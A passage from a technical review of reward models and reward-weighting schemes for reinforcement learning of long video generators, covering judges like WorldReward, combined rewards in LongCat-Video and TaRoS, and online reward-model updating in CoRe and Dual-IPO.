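There is some evidence that the improved judge helps in training. Tang and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned it on the answers their trained judge preferred. This improved the model's results on LongBench, a separate test of long-context tasks. Fine-tuning on the dataset's original answers made the results worse, and a judge trained only on short contexts did not provide useful guidance.

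A developer could apply such a judge to a long story by treating everything written so far as the context and the next passage as the response. The blue coat in chapter eight would then conflict with one relevant passage in a long context, a case much like the judge's training examples. A slow change of tone would be harder to catch, because step 1 relies on a few passages being enough to settle the question.

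### Judging a running memory

A model can also read a long text in chunks and keep notes. If its notes from chapter one record a red coat, it can notice in chapter eight that the coat is now blue without rereading chapter one. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell good notes from bad ones.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 2,400 pairs, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks are reasoning over long documents, answering questions about long dialogues and long-form writing, where the text written so far serves as the notes. They made the worse version in each pair by adding clutter, removing evidence, skipping updates to the notes or altering the writing instructions. They used 13 general-purpose language models as judges.

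Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.75% correct. It was much better at noticing missing information than irrelevant information. When models had read a document from start to finish, Opus preferred the right version in 91% of cases where the other lacked evidence, but in only 48% where the other contained irrelevant information. When both sets of notes led to a correct final answer, the judges Tang and colleagues examined tended to favour whichever set came first. Most judges in their length analysis also became inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens when the two versions swapped places.

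Opus scored 87% on the writing tasks, where the judge had to check the text against the original instructions. The worse versions came from instructions with missing constraints or added interference. The score may not indicate how well Opus would detect a story that contradicts itself about something the instructions never mentioned.

### Short chunks with a shared reference image

For video, *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the advantages of short chunks but gives the judge a fixed point of comparison. Its reward model is for camera-conditioned world models, which generate what a camera would see from a starting image and a series of commands such as "move forward" or "turn left".

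WorldReward compares two videos made from the same image and commands. It divides them into chunks of four commands, about two seconds in the benchmark videos. For each chunk, the judge receives the caption, the commands and six images:

- the source image, which is the first frame of the whole video;
- a grid with the start, middle and end of each command in both videos;
- four panels, one for each command, with its first and last frames in both videos.

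The judge checks each command separately. For example, if the camera should move forward, objects should get larger. The judge then compares visual quality, including stability, plausible motion and faithfulness to the source image. For each chunk, it picks a winner or declares a tie on commands, and does the same for visual quality. The video that wins more chunks wins overall, so two wins, one loss and three ties over six chunks are enough.

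To train the judge, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write judgements for about 100,000 chunks. GPT-5.5 then checked the judgements against the images and revised 42% of them, although two-thirds of the revisions changed only the reasoning. Human reviewers confirmed 87% of the revisions they examined. The resulting judge has 9 billion parameters.

They tested it on 760 new pairs, about 12 seconds long, with human labels for each quality. The table gives the percentage of labels each judge matched, including ties.

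| Judge | Following commands | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 77.63 | 81.32 | 73.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.21 | 79.87 | 69.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.79 | 80.13 | 60.79 |
| VideoAlign | – | 61.32 | 40.13 |

WorldReward's benchmark lead over GPT-5.5 on appearance is 11 pairs and could easily be chance. Its leads on commands and motion are larger. But its advantage mostly disappeared on videos from generators that Wang and colleagues had trained, where it matched individual human judgements 70.3% of the time for commands, against 69.1% for GPT-5.5, and 72.9% against 72.0% for visual quality.

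### Training on one clip at a time

Wang and colleagues used WorldReward to train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, which generates video 16 frames at a time. According to Tencent Hunyuan's *HYWorld 1.5 Tech Report*, places in videos from fast generators of this kind change when the camera returns to them.

In the training procedure from *WorldCompass*, the generator produces the beginning of a video once, then several candidates for the next clip, and the reward compares only those candidates. Ten complete versions of a 20-clip video would require 200 clips, whereas ten candidates for the last clip require 29 (19 shared clips plus the ten candidates). Because all candidates follow the same earlier clips, a difference in reward must come from the new clip.

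WorldReward compares every pair of candidates. A candidate's reward is its share of wins, with a tie counting as half, so one win, one tie and one loss give 0.5. *WorldCompass* estimates the camera's path to check whether the video followed the commands, and averages HPSv3, an image reward, over sampled frames. The next table compares the two rewards on combined movements, such as moving forward while turning.

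| Video length | Commands followed (%): before | WorldCompass | WorldReward | HPSv3 quality: before | WorldCompass | WorldReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 125 frames | 21.74 | 58.20 | 59.96 | −1.05 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| About 253 frames | 19.73 | 55.01 | 57.79 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| About 381 frames | 19.70 | 54.82 | 56.40 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 1.02 |

Both rewards produced large gains that lasted over the longer videos, and WorldReward's were slightly larger. But 381 frames is only about 25 seconds at the benchmark's frame rate. The quality measure, HPSv3, also scores each frame separately, so it can't detect faults in motion or consistency across frames. WorldCompass's quality score was higher on the longest videos than on the shortest, yet Wang and colleagues found pronounced colour shifts in its later frames.

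Human judgements are more informative here. On 200 of the longest pairs, people preferred the visual quality of the generator trained with WorldReward in 49% of judgements and that of the generator trained with WorldCompass in 25%. For following commands, they preferred the WorldReward generator in 40% and the WorldCompass one in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

WorldReward could detect the wrong coat colour if the source image shows the coat. The judge would receive each of the nine blue-coat chunks with a picture of the red coat, and the flawless video could win all nine comparisons. When Wang and colleagues removed the source image, the judge's agreement with people on appearance fell by 2.4 points, so it does seem to use the image. If the woman first appears at second 2, however, the source image doesn't show her coat, and the judge has nothing to compare the blue coat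 with.

The vote also ignores how serious each fault is, because it counts every chunk equally. If the coat in one video changes only in the last chunk, and the other video is slightly blurry but has no other faults, the blurry video could lose two chunks to blur, win one because of the coat, and lose overall.

Comparing candidates with the source image during training can also reward a second visible change. If the coat has already turned blue in the shared history, the comparison favours a candidate in which it suddenly turns back to its original red.

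### Comparing distant frames and shots

*InfLVG* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that compares new frames directly with earlier ones. It extends a video scene by scene, with a new prompt for each scene. It keeps the generator fixed and uses GRPO to train a small network that selects which parts of the earlier video the generator can draw on.

The reward has three parts. To measure consistency, Fang and colleagues take $E$ frames from the new scene and $E$ from everything before it, extract features with a face-recognition network $\phi$, and average the similarity over all pairs:

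$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x^{\text{new}}_j),\,\phi(x^{\text{old}}_i)\big)$$

The other parts measure how well the new scene matches its prompt and whether a vision-language model finds artefacts. Without the prompt term, the selector could score well by keeping the whole history and repeating the previous scene. The unmodified generator also tended to repeat the previous scene. Its face similarity was 0.25, compared with 0.09 for random selection, but its match to the prompt was much worse (0.32 against 0.54).

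This reward covers a long enough span of the video, but it would probably miss a change in the coat. It would detect a changed face, but a recognition network that works well should ignore clothing. The prompt term might help if every prompt specified a red coat.

Several benchmarks for multi-shot videos come closer. *GroundShot* (2026) argues that viewers judge consistency by comparing each later appearance of a person or object with its first clear appearance, which is also the comparison that needs the least computation in the coat example. *VideoMemory* (2026) measures consistency in much the same way. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows recurring characters, objects and places through as many as 50 shots, sometimes with 48 shots between appearances. *MSBench* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rate clothing and colour explicitly. Developers would have to adapt these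 evaluation measures to use them as training rewards.

| Measure | Comparison | Could it catch the coat? |
|---|---|---|
| InfLVG | Faces in new frames with faces in earlier frames | No, except perhaps through the prompt |
| VideoMemory | Middle frame of the first shot with the middle frame of each later shot | Only across shots, and only if the image features respond to the colour |
| EntityBench | Each recurring character, object or place, by image similarity and a language model's judgement | Probably, if the coat appears in several shots |
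| MSBench | Shape, colour, materials and clothing of recurring characters and objects, rated from 1 to 5 | Yes, if the video has at least two detected shots |

The woman in the market appears in one continuous shot, so even MSBench's measure would not apply unless someone first cut the video into artificial shots. However, its judge ignores changes that the script explains, and this rule would suit a training reward well. Without it, a reward would penalise a video for showing a woman taking off her coat, even when the script calls for it.

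Averaging can also hide a consistency failure. *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (2026) averages EntityBench's 21 consistency metrics into one score. If the coat's colour change lowered one metric from its maximum to its minimum and left the rest unchanged, the score would fall by less than 5% of the scale. Similarly, if the coat turned blue in just one of the 13 later chunks, the average similarity to the first chunk would hardly change, but the lowest similarity would still reveal the change.

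High consistency between shots, like high consistency between frames, is not enough to make a video good. *REEL* (2026) presents a learned visual memory for long videos. Two simpler memory methods scored higher on consistency on one benchmark, although REEL was better at following prompts and telling a coherent story.

A test like Li, Gao and colleagues' motion ladder would show which rewards can detect a change in the coat's colour. A developer could take a consistent one-minute video and recolour the coat after second 24, after second 50 or for only two seconds, leaving everything else unchanged. The developer could also use a second original video, in which the script calls for a new coat, to check that the reward doesn't penalise every change.

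## Combining several rewards without losing one of them

None of the rewards described so far measures everything viewers care about. HPSv3 scores single frames, PhyMotion checks whether a real body could move as shown, and InfLVG's face comparison would probably miss a change of clothes. Developers therefore often train on several rewards at once, which they have to combine because GRPO needs a single advantage for each clip.

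Keeping the scores separate until that point lets a developer see which one fell and change their weights without collecting new labels. An overall score can hide opposite changes, as when freezing a clip raised VideoReward's motion-quality score and lowered its text-alignment score by about as much. Somebody still has to choose the weights, though, and choosing them badly is the error that Pan and colleagues call misweighting.

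### How the weights decide which clip wins

Suppose a generator produces four clips for one prompt, and two rewards score them from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Clip | Sharpness | Motion | Total, 80% sharpness and 20% motion | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and still | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Slightly soft, natural movement | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Fairly sharp, little movement | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
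| Blurry, a lot of movement | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

With the first set of weights, the still clip has the highest total, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.1. With equal weights, the still clip has the lowest total and an advantage of −1.1, while the clip with natural movement has an advantage of 1.6.

The still clip wins when sharpness has more than two-thirds of the weight, and the blurry clip wins when sharpness has less than a quarter. The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each reward. If sharpness ran from 0 to 100 instead, equal weights would act like 91% on sharpness and 9% on the other reward, and the still clip would win.

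The two-quality Gaussian example shows how much weight the reward must give to motion. Suppose both qualities have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward is $a + wm$. The average of $m$ then changes in proportion to $\rho + w$, so with $\rho = -0.4$ a weight of 0.4 keeps motion constant. Sharpness gains 8% less than it would without the motion term, the same reduction as when motion is held fixed directly. A smaller weight only slows the loss of motion. If $\rho$ becomes more negative during training, the weight that kept motion constant at the start becomes too small.

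### Normalising before or after adding

A developer can add the rewards and then compute GRPO's advantage from the total, or compute an advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. *GDPO* (2026) argues for the second approach because the first discards information.

Suppose two pass-or-fail rewards score groups of two clips. In one group, the better clip passes one test and the other passes neither, so their totals are 1 and 0. In another group, the better clip passes both tests and the other passes neither, so their totals are 2 and 0. Normalising the totals by each group's standard deviation gives the better clip an advantage of 1 in both groups. If we instead normalise each reward before adding them, the better clip's advantage is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. *GDPO* then rescales these advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the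 updates larger.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves a more general version. Adding the rewards first gives any two outputs in a group with the same weighted total the same advantage, even if their individual rewards are very different. In the table above, the last two clips tie at 5.5 with equal weights. Normalising before adding gives them −0.02 and −0.41.

Normalising each reward before combining them also prevents one from dominating because of its scale. When *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two language-model rewards before normalising, one contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other, and accuracy was lower.

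Normalising each reward separately doesn't give them all equal influence, though. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still increase each other's influence on the total. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) adds that separate normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards continue to interfere with each other.

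### A motion reward against stillness in LongCat-Video

LongCat-Video is a generator with 13.6 billion parameters that the Chinese company Meituan released in October 2025. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), its clips tended to be static when the team trained it on the image reward HPSv3 alone. The team therefore used four rewards, each with a weight of 1.

| Reward | Model | How it scores a clip |
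|---|---|---|
| General visual quality | HPSv3 | Averages all frames, using the same general prompt for every clip |
| Match to the caption | HPSv3 | Uses the clip's own caption and only the best-scoring 30% of frames |
| Motion quality | VideoAlign, fine-tuned on the team's own labels | Receives the clip in grayscale |
| Text alignment | VideoAlign, fine-tuned on the team's own labels | Receives the clip in colour |

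The motion model had preferred particular colours, so the team removed colour from both its training data and the clips it scored. Its validation loss began to rise later than that of a colour version, which suggests that it overfitted more slowly. However, grayscale hides any colour change that leaves brightness the same, so a coat could turn from red to an equally bright blue without affecting the motion score.

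The team computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_{\max,k}}$$

Here $R_k(x_i)$ is reward $k$ for clip $i$, $\mu_k$ is its average over the clips for the same prompt, and $w_k$ is its weight. Unusually, the formula divides by $\sigma_{\max,k}$, the largest standard deviation of reward $k$ in any group in the batch. In the earlier example of clips scoring 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01, dividing by the group's own standard deviation gave the last clip an advantage of 1.7. If another group in the batch scored 2, 3, 3 and 4, the LongCat-Video formula would reduce that advantage to 0.01.

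This protects training from noise in the reward model, but it can also change the balance between rewards. Each group contains only four clips, all started from the same noise. If all four are nearly still, their motion scores barely differ, so the motion advantages are close to zero and the ranking of the clips depends mostly on the other rewards. A single prompt with widely varying motion scores would also shrink the motion advantages for every other prompt in the batch.

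The equal weights still favour HPSv3, because two of the four rewards come from it. As an invented example, suppose that the two HPSv3 scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at −0.4 with the motion score, that text alignment is uncorrelated with the other three, and that all four have the same variance. In the Gaussian model, each score changes in proportion to its covariance with the total, which is $1 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 1.4$ for each HPSv3 score but only $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$ for motion. If the HPSv3 scores each correlated at −0.6 with motion, motion's covariance with the total would be −0.2, and motion would decline despite having its own reward.

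The Meituan team says that its rewards constrain one another and so prevent over-optimisation of any one of them. As evidence, the team shows curves of the rewards during combined training and pictures comparing clips from single-reward and combined training. It gives no table of motion or human ratings for the two kinds of training, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rising reward curves are also weak evidence, because a generator can raise a motion reward without producing more natural motion.

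The benchmark results compare finished systems, so they can't isolate the effect of the rewards either. LongCat-Video scored 62.11 on VBench-2.0, behind Veo 3 (66.72) and Vidu Q1 (62.70), but had the highest score for common sense, which includes motion rationality. In the team's own image-to-video test, it had the highest visual quality of four generators and the lowest motion quality. A reward mixture weighted towards HPSv3 could explain this difference, but so could an earlier stage of training, since the reinforcement learning used only text-to-video prompts.

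### Changing the weights during training

In *Growing with the Generator*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed reward weights that change as the generator improves. Their 2026 revision, *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, renamed the method TaRoS. It addresses two failures of fixed rewards.

A composite score can rise without every reward in it improving. If visual quality is easy to raise and text alignment is hard, the generator can increase the total by improving only visual quality, even if text alignment gets worse. The scores of different samples can also bunch together during training, as Li, Liang and colleagues observed. When this happens, LongCat-Video makes smaller updates, whereas TaRoS is meant to shift weight to a reward that still gives the clips different scores.

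The method has three stages. The first rewards visual quality, the second adds temporal consistency, and the third adds text alignment. Later stages keep the earlier criteria, which should help to prevent the generator from losing what it has gained. The weight of reward $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\alpha g_j}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha g_l}}$$

so the weights always sum to one, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the transition between rewards sharper. In the 2025 version, the score $g_j$ is

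$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(r_{j-1}) - S(r_j)\big]$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the group's average on reward $j$, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, $h$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second part. $S$ is the Hoyer index, which is supposed to show when a reward has stopped separating the clips:

$$S(r) = \frac{\sqrt G - \|r\|_1/\|r\|_2}{\sqrt G - 1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of clips in the group, $\|r\|_1$ is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

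The printed formula doesn't match the explanation. Li, Liang and colleagues interpret a high $S$ as a sign that most clips have similar scores, but $S$ is 0 when four clips all score 0.8, and 1 when one clip scores 0.8 and the other three score zero. As written, the formula therefore reduces the next reward's weight when the previous reward stops separating the clips. The first part of the formula also gives a reward more weight once the generator does well on it. The code may do what the explanation describes, but implementing the equations as printed would produce different behaviour.

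To test whether changing the weights helps, the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 in several ways. They used Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to provide the rewards and VideoAlign to score the results.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 |
| Visual quality only | 3.481 | 0.310 | −1.502 |
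| First two stages | 3.493 | 0.297 | −1.502 |
| All three rewards added together | 3.366 | 0.301 | −1.077 |
| Changing weights, all three stages | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 |

Simply adding the rewards improved text alignment but lowered visual quality, a loss that a composite score can hide. The paper's text reports that visual quality improved in this run, but the number it quotes is from the run trained only on visual quality. Changing the weights improved all three scores. However, motion quality was just as high after training on visual quality alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the temporal reward improved motion.

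The gains on VBench are modest. DanceGRPO with VideoAlign left the total score almost unchanged, at 79.46. According to the revised paper, TaRoS reached 79.84 with the same judge and 80.56 with a 72-billion-parameter judge. TaRoS itself therefore added 0.38 points over DanceGRPO, and changing the judge added another 0.72, nearly two-thirds of the full improvement.

The 2025 version also reports dynamic degree, which the revised results table leaves out. It was 56.94% before training (equivalent to 41 moving clips out of 72), 58.33% after DanceGRPO (42), and 55.56% (40) or 58.33% (42) with the new method, depending on the size of the judge. Neither method noticeably reduced motion, so this comparison can't show whether changing the weights would prevent such a loss.

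Li, Liang and colleagues prefer the larger judge partly because they believe VideoAlign favours certain kinds of content. They scored 2,000 real videos in 20 categories and compared the category averages. The standard deviation of those averages, as a percentage of their mean, was about 56% for VideoAlign and 3.4% for the larger judge. But VideoAlign's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 10 to all its scores would reduce its percentage without changing any preferences. GRPO also compares only clips made for the same prompt, so a bonus for a whole category would mostly cancel out.

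### Six rewards at once

*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) describes LingBot-Video, a video generator intended partly for simulating robots. Its developers trained it with GRPO on six rewards. The last column of the table shows how each reward, judging by its definition, would probably respond to a frozen clip if the prompt described an action.

| Reward | How it scores a clip | Frozen clip |
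|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Statistics of HPSv3 scores over the frames | High |
| Text alignment | A vision-language model checks each described action in its expected time window | Low |
| Dynamic degree | A vision-language model rates the intensity of motion from 1 to 5 | Low |
| Motion coherence | Estimates the speed of events and penalises artificial slow motion | Unclear, since there is no speed to estimate |
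| Human-motion consistency | A trained model looks for five kinds of fault, such as extra limbs and distorted faces | High if the body looks right |
| Physical plausibility | Checks for physical errors and whether the action reaches its intended result | Mixed, because nothing breaks physical laws but the action is missing |

The developers included dynamic degree to counter static outputs. They chose a vision-language model over optical flow so that the reward would respond to the subject's movement, which addresses the weakness that Ashutosh and colleagues found in optical flow. The text-alignment reward also encourages the generator to show the requested action.

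As in LongCat-Video, they normalised each reward before adding it, but they used each group's own standard deviation, so tiny differences in motion scores can again produce large advantages. The 1-to-5 ratings make this less likely, because the motion advantages are all zero when every clip in a group gets the same rating. But the motion reward then gives the generator no information about how to improve.

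The main text doesn't give values for the six weights or include an ablation, a run that leaves out one reward to measure its effect. Its before-and-after pictures show fewer deformed hands and fewer objects passing through each other after post-training. LingBot-Video also had the highest average on RBench, a robotics benchmark, with 0.620 against 0.581 for Cosmos3 Super, the next-best open model. Its architecture and its data, which include more than 70,000 hours of robot and first-person footage, could account for much of that lead.

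### Qualities that no reward measures

LongCat-Video, TaRoS and LingBot-Video cannot distinguish between two clips for the same prompt that get identical scores on every reward component. Both clips get the same advantage however the scores are normalised or weighted, even if the weights change during training.

Reinforcement learning for Meituan's LongCat-Video used 93-frame clips, about six seconds at 15 frames per second, and TaRoS used 53-frame clips. A fault that takes 24 seconds to appear, such as the coat's change of colour, can't affect any reward in either setup. The Meituan team found that the improvements carried over to video continuation, but left a penalty for deterioration in long videos to future work.

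Reweighting can still change an unmeasured quality by accident. For example, giving sharpness more weight will also make colours more consistent if the two qualities are correlated in the generator's outputs, while giving motion more weight will make colours less consistent if colour consistency is correlated with stillness. A developer who doesn't measure colour consistency can't tell which of these is happening.

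One method in LingBot-Video's post-training doesn't depend on the six rewards, so it could improve qualities they miss. Like *Reg-DPO*, it treats real clips as winners and generated clips as losers. Real clips usually have consistent colours and natural movement, even if no reward measures them. But the method shares *Reg-DPO*'s risk of teaching the generator irrelevant differences between real and generated clips.

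A reward can also measure something other than what it is named for. LongCat-Video's motion reward started from VideoAlign, whose motion-quality score rose when Li, Gao and colleagues froze edited clips. Further training on Meituan's labels may have corrected this, but the technical report includes no test with damaged clips. If the motion reward still scored frozen clips higher, giving it more weight would make the generator's videos stiller.

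## Updating the reward model while the generator changes

Even a well-balanced set of rewards can become inaccurate during training, because each update moves the generator's output further from the clips the reward models learned from. One remedy is to keep updating the reward model during training.

### Scoring the latent directly

In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue on practical grounds for rewards that skip the decoder. Backpropagating a reward on finished frames requires decoding the latent and keeping the decoder's intermediate results in memory. Their GPUs ran out of memory when they tried this with all 81 frames of a clip. Decoding only the first frame took 55 GB and 72 seconds per training step. Their method, process reward feedback learning (PRFL), scores all 81 frames in latent form using 67 GB and 51 seconds per step.

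The reward model reuses the first eight of the 40 blocks in a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, pools their features into one vector and converts that into a score. Mi and colleagues trained it on about 23,500 generated portrait clips that annotators had marked as good or bad. They added a random amount of noise to each clip, so the model also learned to score partly denoised clips. The reward can therefore be used at any stage of denoising, including the stages that determine a clip's overall motion. The table compares training at different stages. The models in the PRFL rows also had ordinary training on real clips.

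| Training | Dynamic degree, own prompts | Dynamic degree, VBench prompts | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 68.06 | 74.38 |
| Real clips only | 44 | 62.50 | 84.80 |
| PRFL, early denoising steps | 51 | 48.61 | 78.47 |
| PRFL, middle steps | 51 | 76.39 | 80.92 |
| PRFL, late steps | 44 | 58.33 | 84.07 |
| PRFL, all steps | 68 | 76.39 | 89.84 |

Scoring late steps did not increase motion beyond what training on real clips had achieved, while scoring middle steps increased it on both sets of prompts. This fits the idea that a reward on half-denoised latents affects motion more directly than a reward on finished frames. Scoring early steps increased motion on one set of prompts and reduced it on the other, which is harder to explain.

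Motion increased in PRFL even though its reward stayed fixed, whereas it decreased in Su and colleagues' fixed-reward run. PRFL's training wasn't especially short, since one pass over the data takes roughly 800 updates at the batch size used. The labels may have helped because they covered physical plausibility and deformed bodies, though a video of a motionless person could meet both criteria. Mi and colleagues also used a much larger generator and kept the reward model's blocks separate from it. No experiment isolates any of these differences, so the two runs show only that a fixed latent reward is risky but doesn't always fail.

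Mi and colleagues also tested two latent reward models on clips from Veo 3 and HunyuanVideo. The model trained on clips from those generators was 85.6% accurate, and the one trained on Wan2.1 clips was 74.4% accurate. This 11-point gap appeared before anyone had optimised a generator against the reward. The second model's accuracy rose from 70% on the cleanest latents to 81% on the noisiest, so they suggest that it had learned texture patterns peculiar to Wan2.1, which heavy noise hides. But the gap between the two models was about the same at both extremes (7 and 6 points) and reached 16 points in between, which makes the texture explanation doubtful.

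Optimisation in latent space can very quickly produce clips unfamiliar to the reward model. Su and colleagues examined a generator trained against a fixed reward and compared its clips with real ones. In the reward model's feature space, only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group, so the features separated real and generated clips almost perfectly. The reward model still gave the generated clips uniformly high scores. Its features contained the information needed to score them differently, but its training had never included such clips.

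### One round of CoRe

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the reward model's head, the small part that turns features into a score. Each training example consists of a prompt and two existing clips, one good and one poor. A round has five steps:

1. The generator starts from noise and produces a partly denoised clip for the prompt.
2. The procedure adds noise to the good and poor clips until all three are equally noisy.
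3. The head takes one update on the three clips.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat with fresh clips until the head has had ten updates. The generator doesn't change during this time.
5. The head stays fixed while the generator produces another clip and takes a single update, with the gradient passing through only the last denoising step.

The head's loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{gen}}-\ell_{\text{good}}}\right) + 0.5\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\,\ell_{\text{poor}}-\ell_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

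where each $\ell$ is a clip's score before conversion to a 0–1 scale. Both terms are ordinary Bradley-Terry losses in which the good clip should win. Suppose the good clip scores 1, the poor clip 0 and the generated clip 3. The first term is 2.13 and the second 0.16, so the next update mainly lowers the score of the overrated generated clip.

Nobody looks at the new clip. The loss assumes that the good clip is better, which would be wrong if the generator ever produced a better one.

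Without the poor clip, the head would be a plain discriminator that learns to tell existing clips from generated ones. Su and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. A discriminator can succeed by picking up traces of the generator that no viewer would notice, and removing those traces doesn't make a video better. It also stops providing a useful gradient once generated clips look like existing ones. Even then, the poor clip gives the head a difference in quality to learn. The argument is reasonable, but they report no run without the poor clips.

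Su and colleagues call both existing clips real videos, but their pairs come from VideoDPO, whose clips are generated and whose automatic ranking partly favours still clips. If they used those pairs unchanged, the good clips came from another generator, and the ranking may already place clips with motion too low.

The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{gen}}) \;+\; \lambda\left[1-e^{-\|z_{\text{gen}}-z_{\text{good}}\|^2/2\sigma^2}\right] \;+\; 1.5\,L_{\text{flow}}$$

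The first part is a relative target, which falls to zero once the generated clip scores as high as the good clip for the same prompt. The second part, the kernel anchor, pulls the generated clip's features $z$ towards those of the good clip. $L_{\text{flow}}$ is the usual flow-matching loss on existing clips.

An earlier version of the method used an absolute target of 0.9 on the 0–1 scale. The head scored both existing and generated clips at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the reward pushed it at every step. With the relative target, the reward did not push the generator on 44% of the steps.

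### Updating the reward was not enough by itself

All the trained runs in this table kept updating the head. The last column averages the six VBench quality measures, including the three shown. For the runs from the shared checkpoint, this average comes from Su and colleagues' full list of scores.

| Generator objective | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
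| Before training | – | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.4 |
| Absolute target, higher learning rate | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 | 82.0 |
| The same run | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 | 71.9 |
| Absolute target, lower learning rate | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.6 |
| The same run | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.4 |
| Absolute target, from shared checkpoint | 500 | 56.94 | 64.09 | 96.74 | 79.1 |
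| Relative target, from shared checkpoint | 500 | 69.44 | 65.85 | 95.88 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |
| CoRe, headline result | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.1 |

With an absolute target and no kernel anchor, motion rose and then collapsed at both learning rates. At the higher rate, the number of moving clips fell from 51 of 72 to 12 between steps 400 and 450. Updating the head ten times for every generator update did not prevent the collapse.

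The relative target kept motion near its original level. The kernel anchor added 12 to 15 points, although those runs also seem to have lasted longer, judging by their step numbers. According to Su and colleagues, the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the matched good clip. Much of CoRe's gain in motion therefore seems to come from imitation, and the reward may have contributed little.

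Imitation also lowered some scores. Subject consistency stayed at 98 for static clips but fell from 95 to 90 for moving ones. Imaging quality for static clips fell from 70.4 to 66.2, which Su and colleagues attribute to the generator adopting the look of its 480p training clips. Both measures remain below the base model's even in the main result.

The headline result needs some caution because it matches neither of the kernel-anchor runs in the full list. Its dynamic degree of 86.72 also isn't a possible percentage of 72 clips, as the nearest possible values are 86.11 and 87.50. The two listed runs have about the same average as the untrained generator, so the claim of a clear overall gain on these measures depends on the headline result.

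Su and colleagues report that scores rose from 83.96 to 84.92 on the full VBench and from 56.3 to 58.03 on VBench-2.0. They did not ask people to compare the videos. Training took only about eight GPU-hours, including the warm-up.

The experiments also lack a run that combines the relative target and the kernel anchor with a fixed head, so they can't show how much the updates contributed. A matched clip can help without any updating. *Diffusion-DRF* keeps its judge fixed but gives it a real video with the same caption when it answers questions about physics and visual quality. With the matched videos, the VBench-2.0 score after training was 55.38, compared with 53.15 without real videos, 53.06 with real videos from other captions and 52.99 before training.

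SHIFT provides more direct evidence for updating the reward model. Its comparison varied only whether the discriminators kept learning, and the VBench score dropped only when they did not.

### Alternating longer rounds

A developer can also train the generator for a long time before updating the reward model. *Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *McSc*) does this in rounds. Its reward model is a vision-language model trained on 6,000 human-labelled pairs. In each round, the generator makes eight clips per prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the generator trains on about 100,000 such pairs with DPO. Another version uses KTO instead, which learns from clips labelled individually as good or bad.

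To update itself for the next round, the reward model judges each new pair several times and takes the majority vote. It then trains on its 20,000 or so most confident labels and the original human labels. The team accepts the update only if the model still agrees with at least 75% of human labels on a separate test set and the generator's VBench scores don't fall. Since the reward model starts at about 81% agreement, it could lose about six points and still pass the agreement check.

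A 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX had a VBench score of 82.74. Another round of training raised the score to 82.91 with an updated reward model but lowered it to 82.33 with a fixed one. This supports updating the reward model, but the difference is small and each score seems to come from one run.

The results for motion are more encouraging. Over three rounds of the KTO version, dynamic degree rose from 59.86 to 69.46 while subject consistency stayed at 96.8. But the generator's loss also included real videos, and Yang and colleagues don't report dynamic degree for the run with a fixed reward model, so the increase may not be due to the reward model updates.

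A reward model that fits the generator better may not improve it much. On new clips from CogVideoX and Wan2.1, one such model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 65% for VideoAlign. After one round of DPO, the resulting generators scored 81.54 and 81.27 on VBench.

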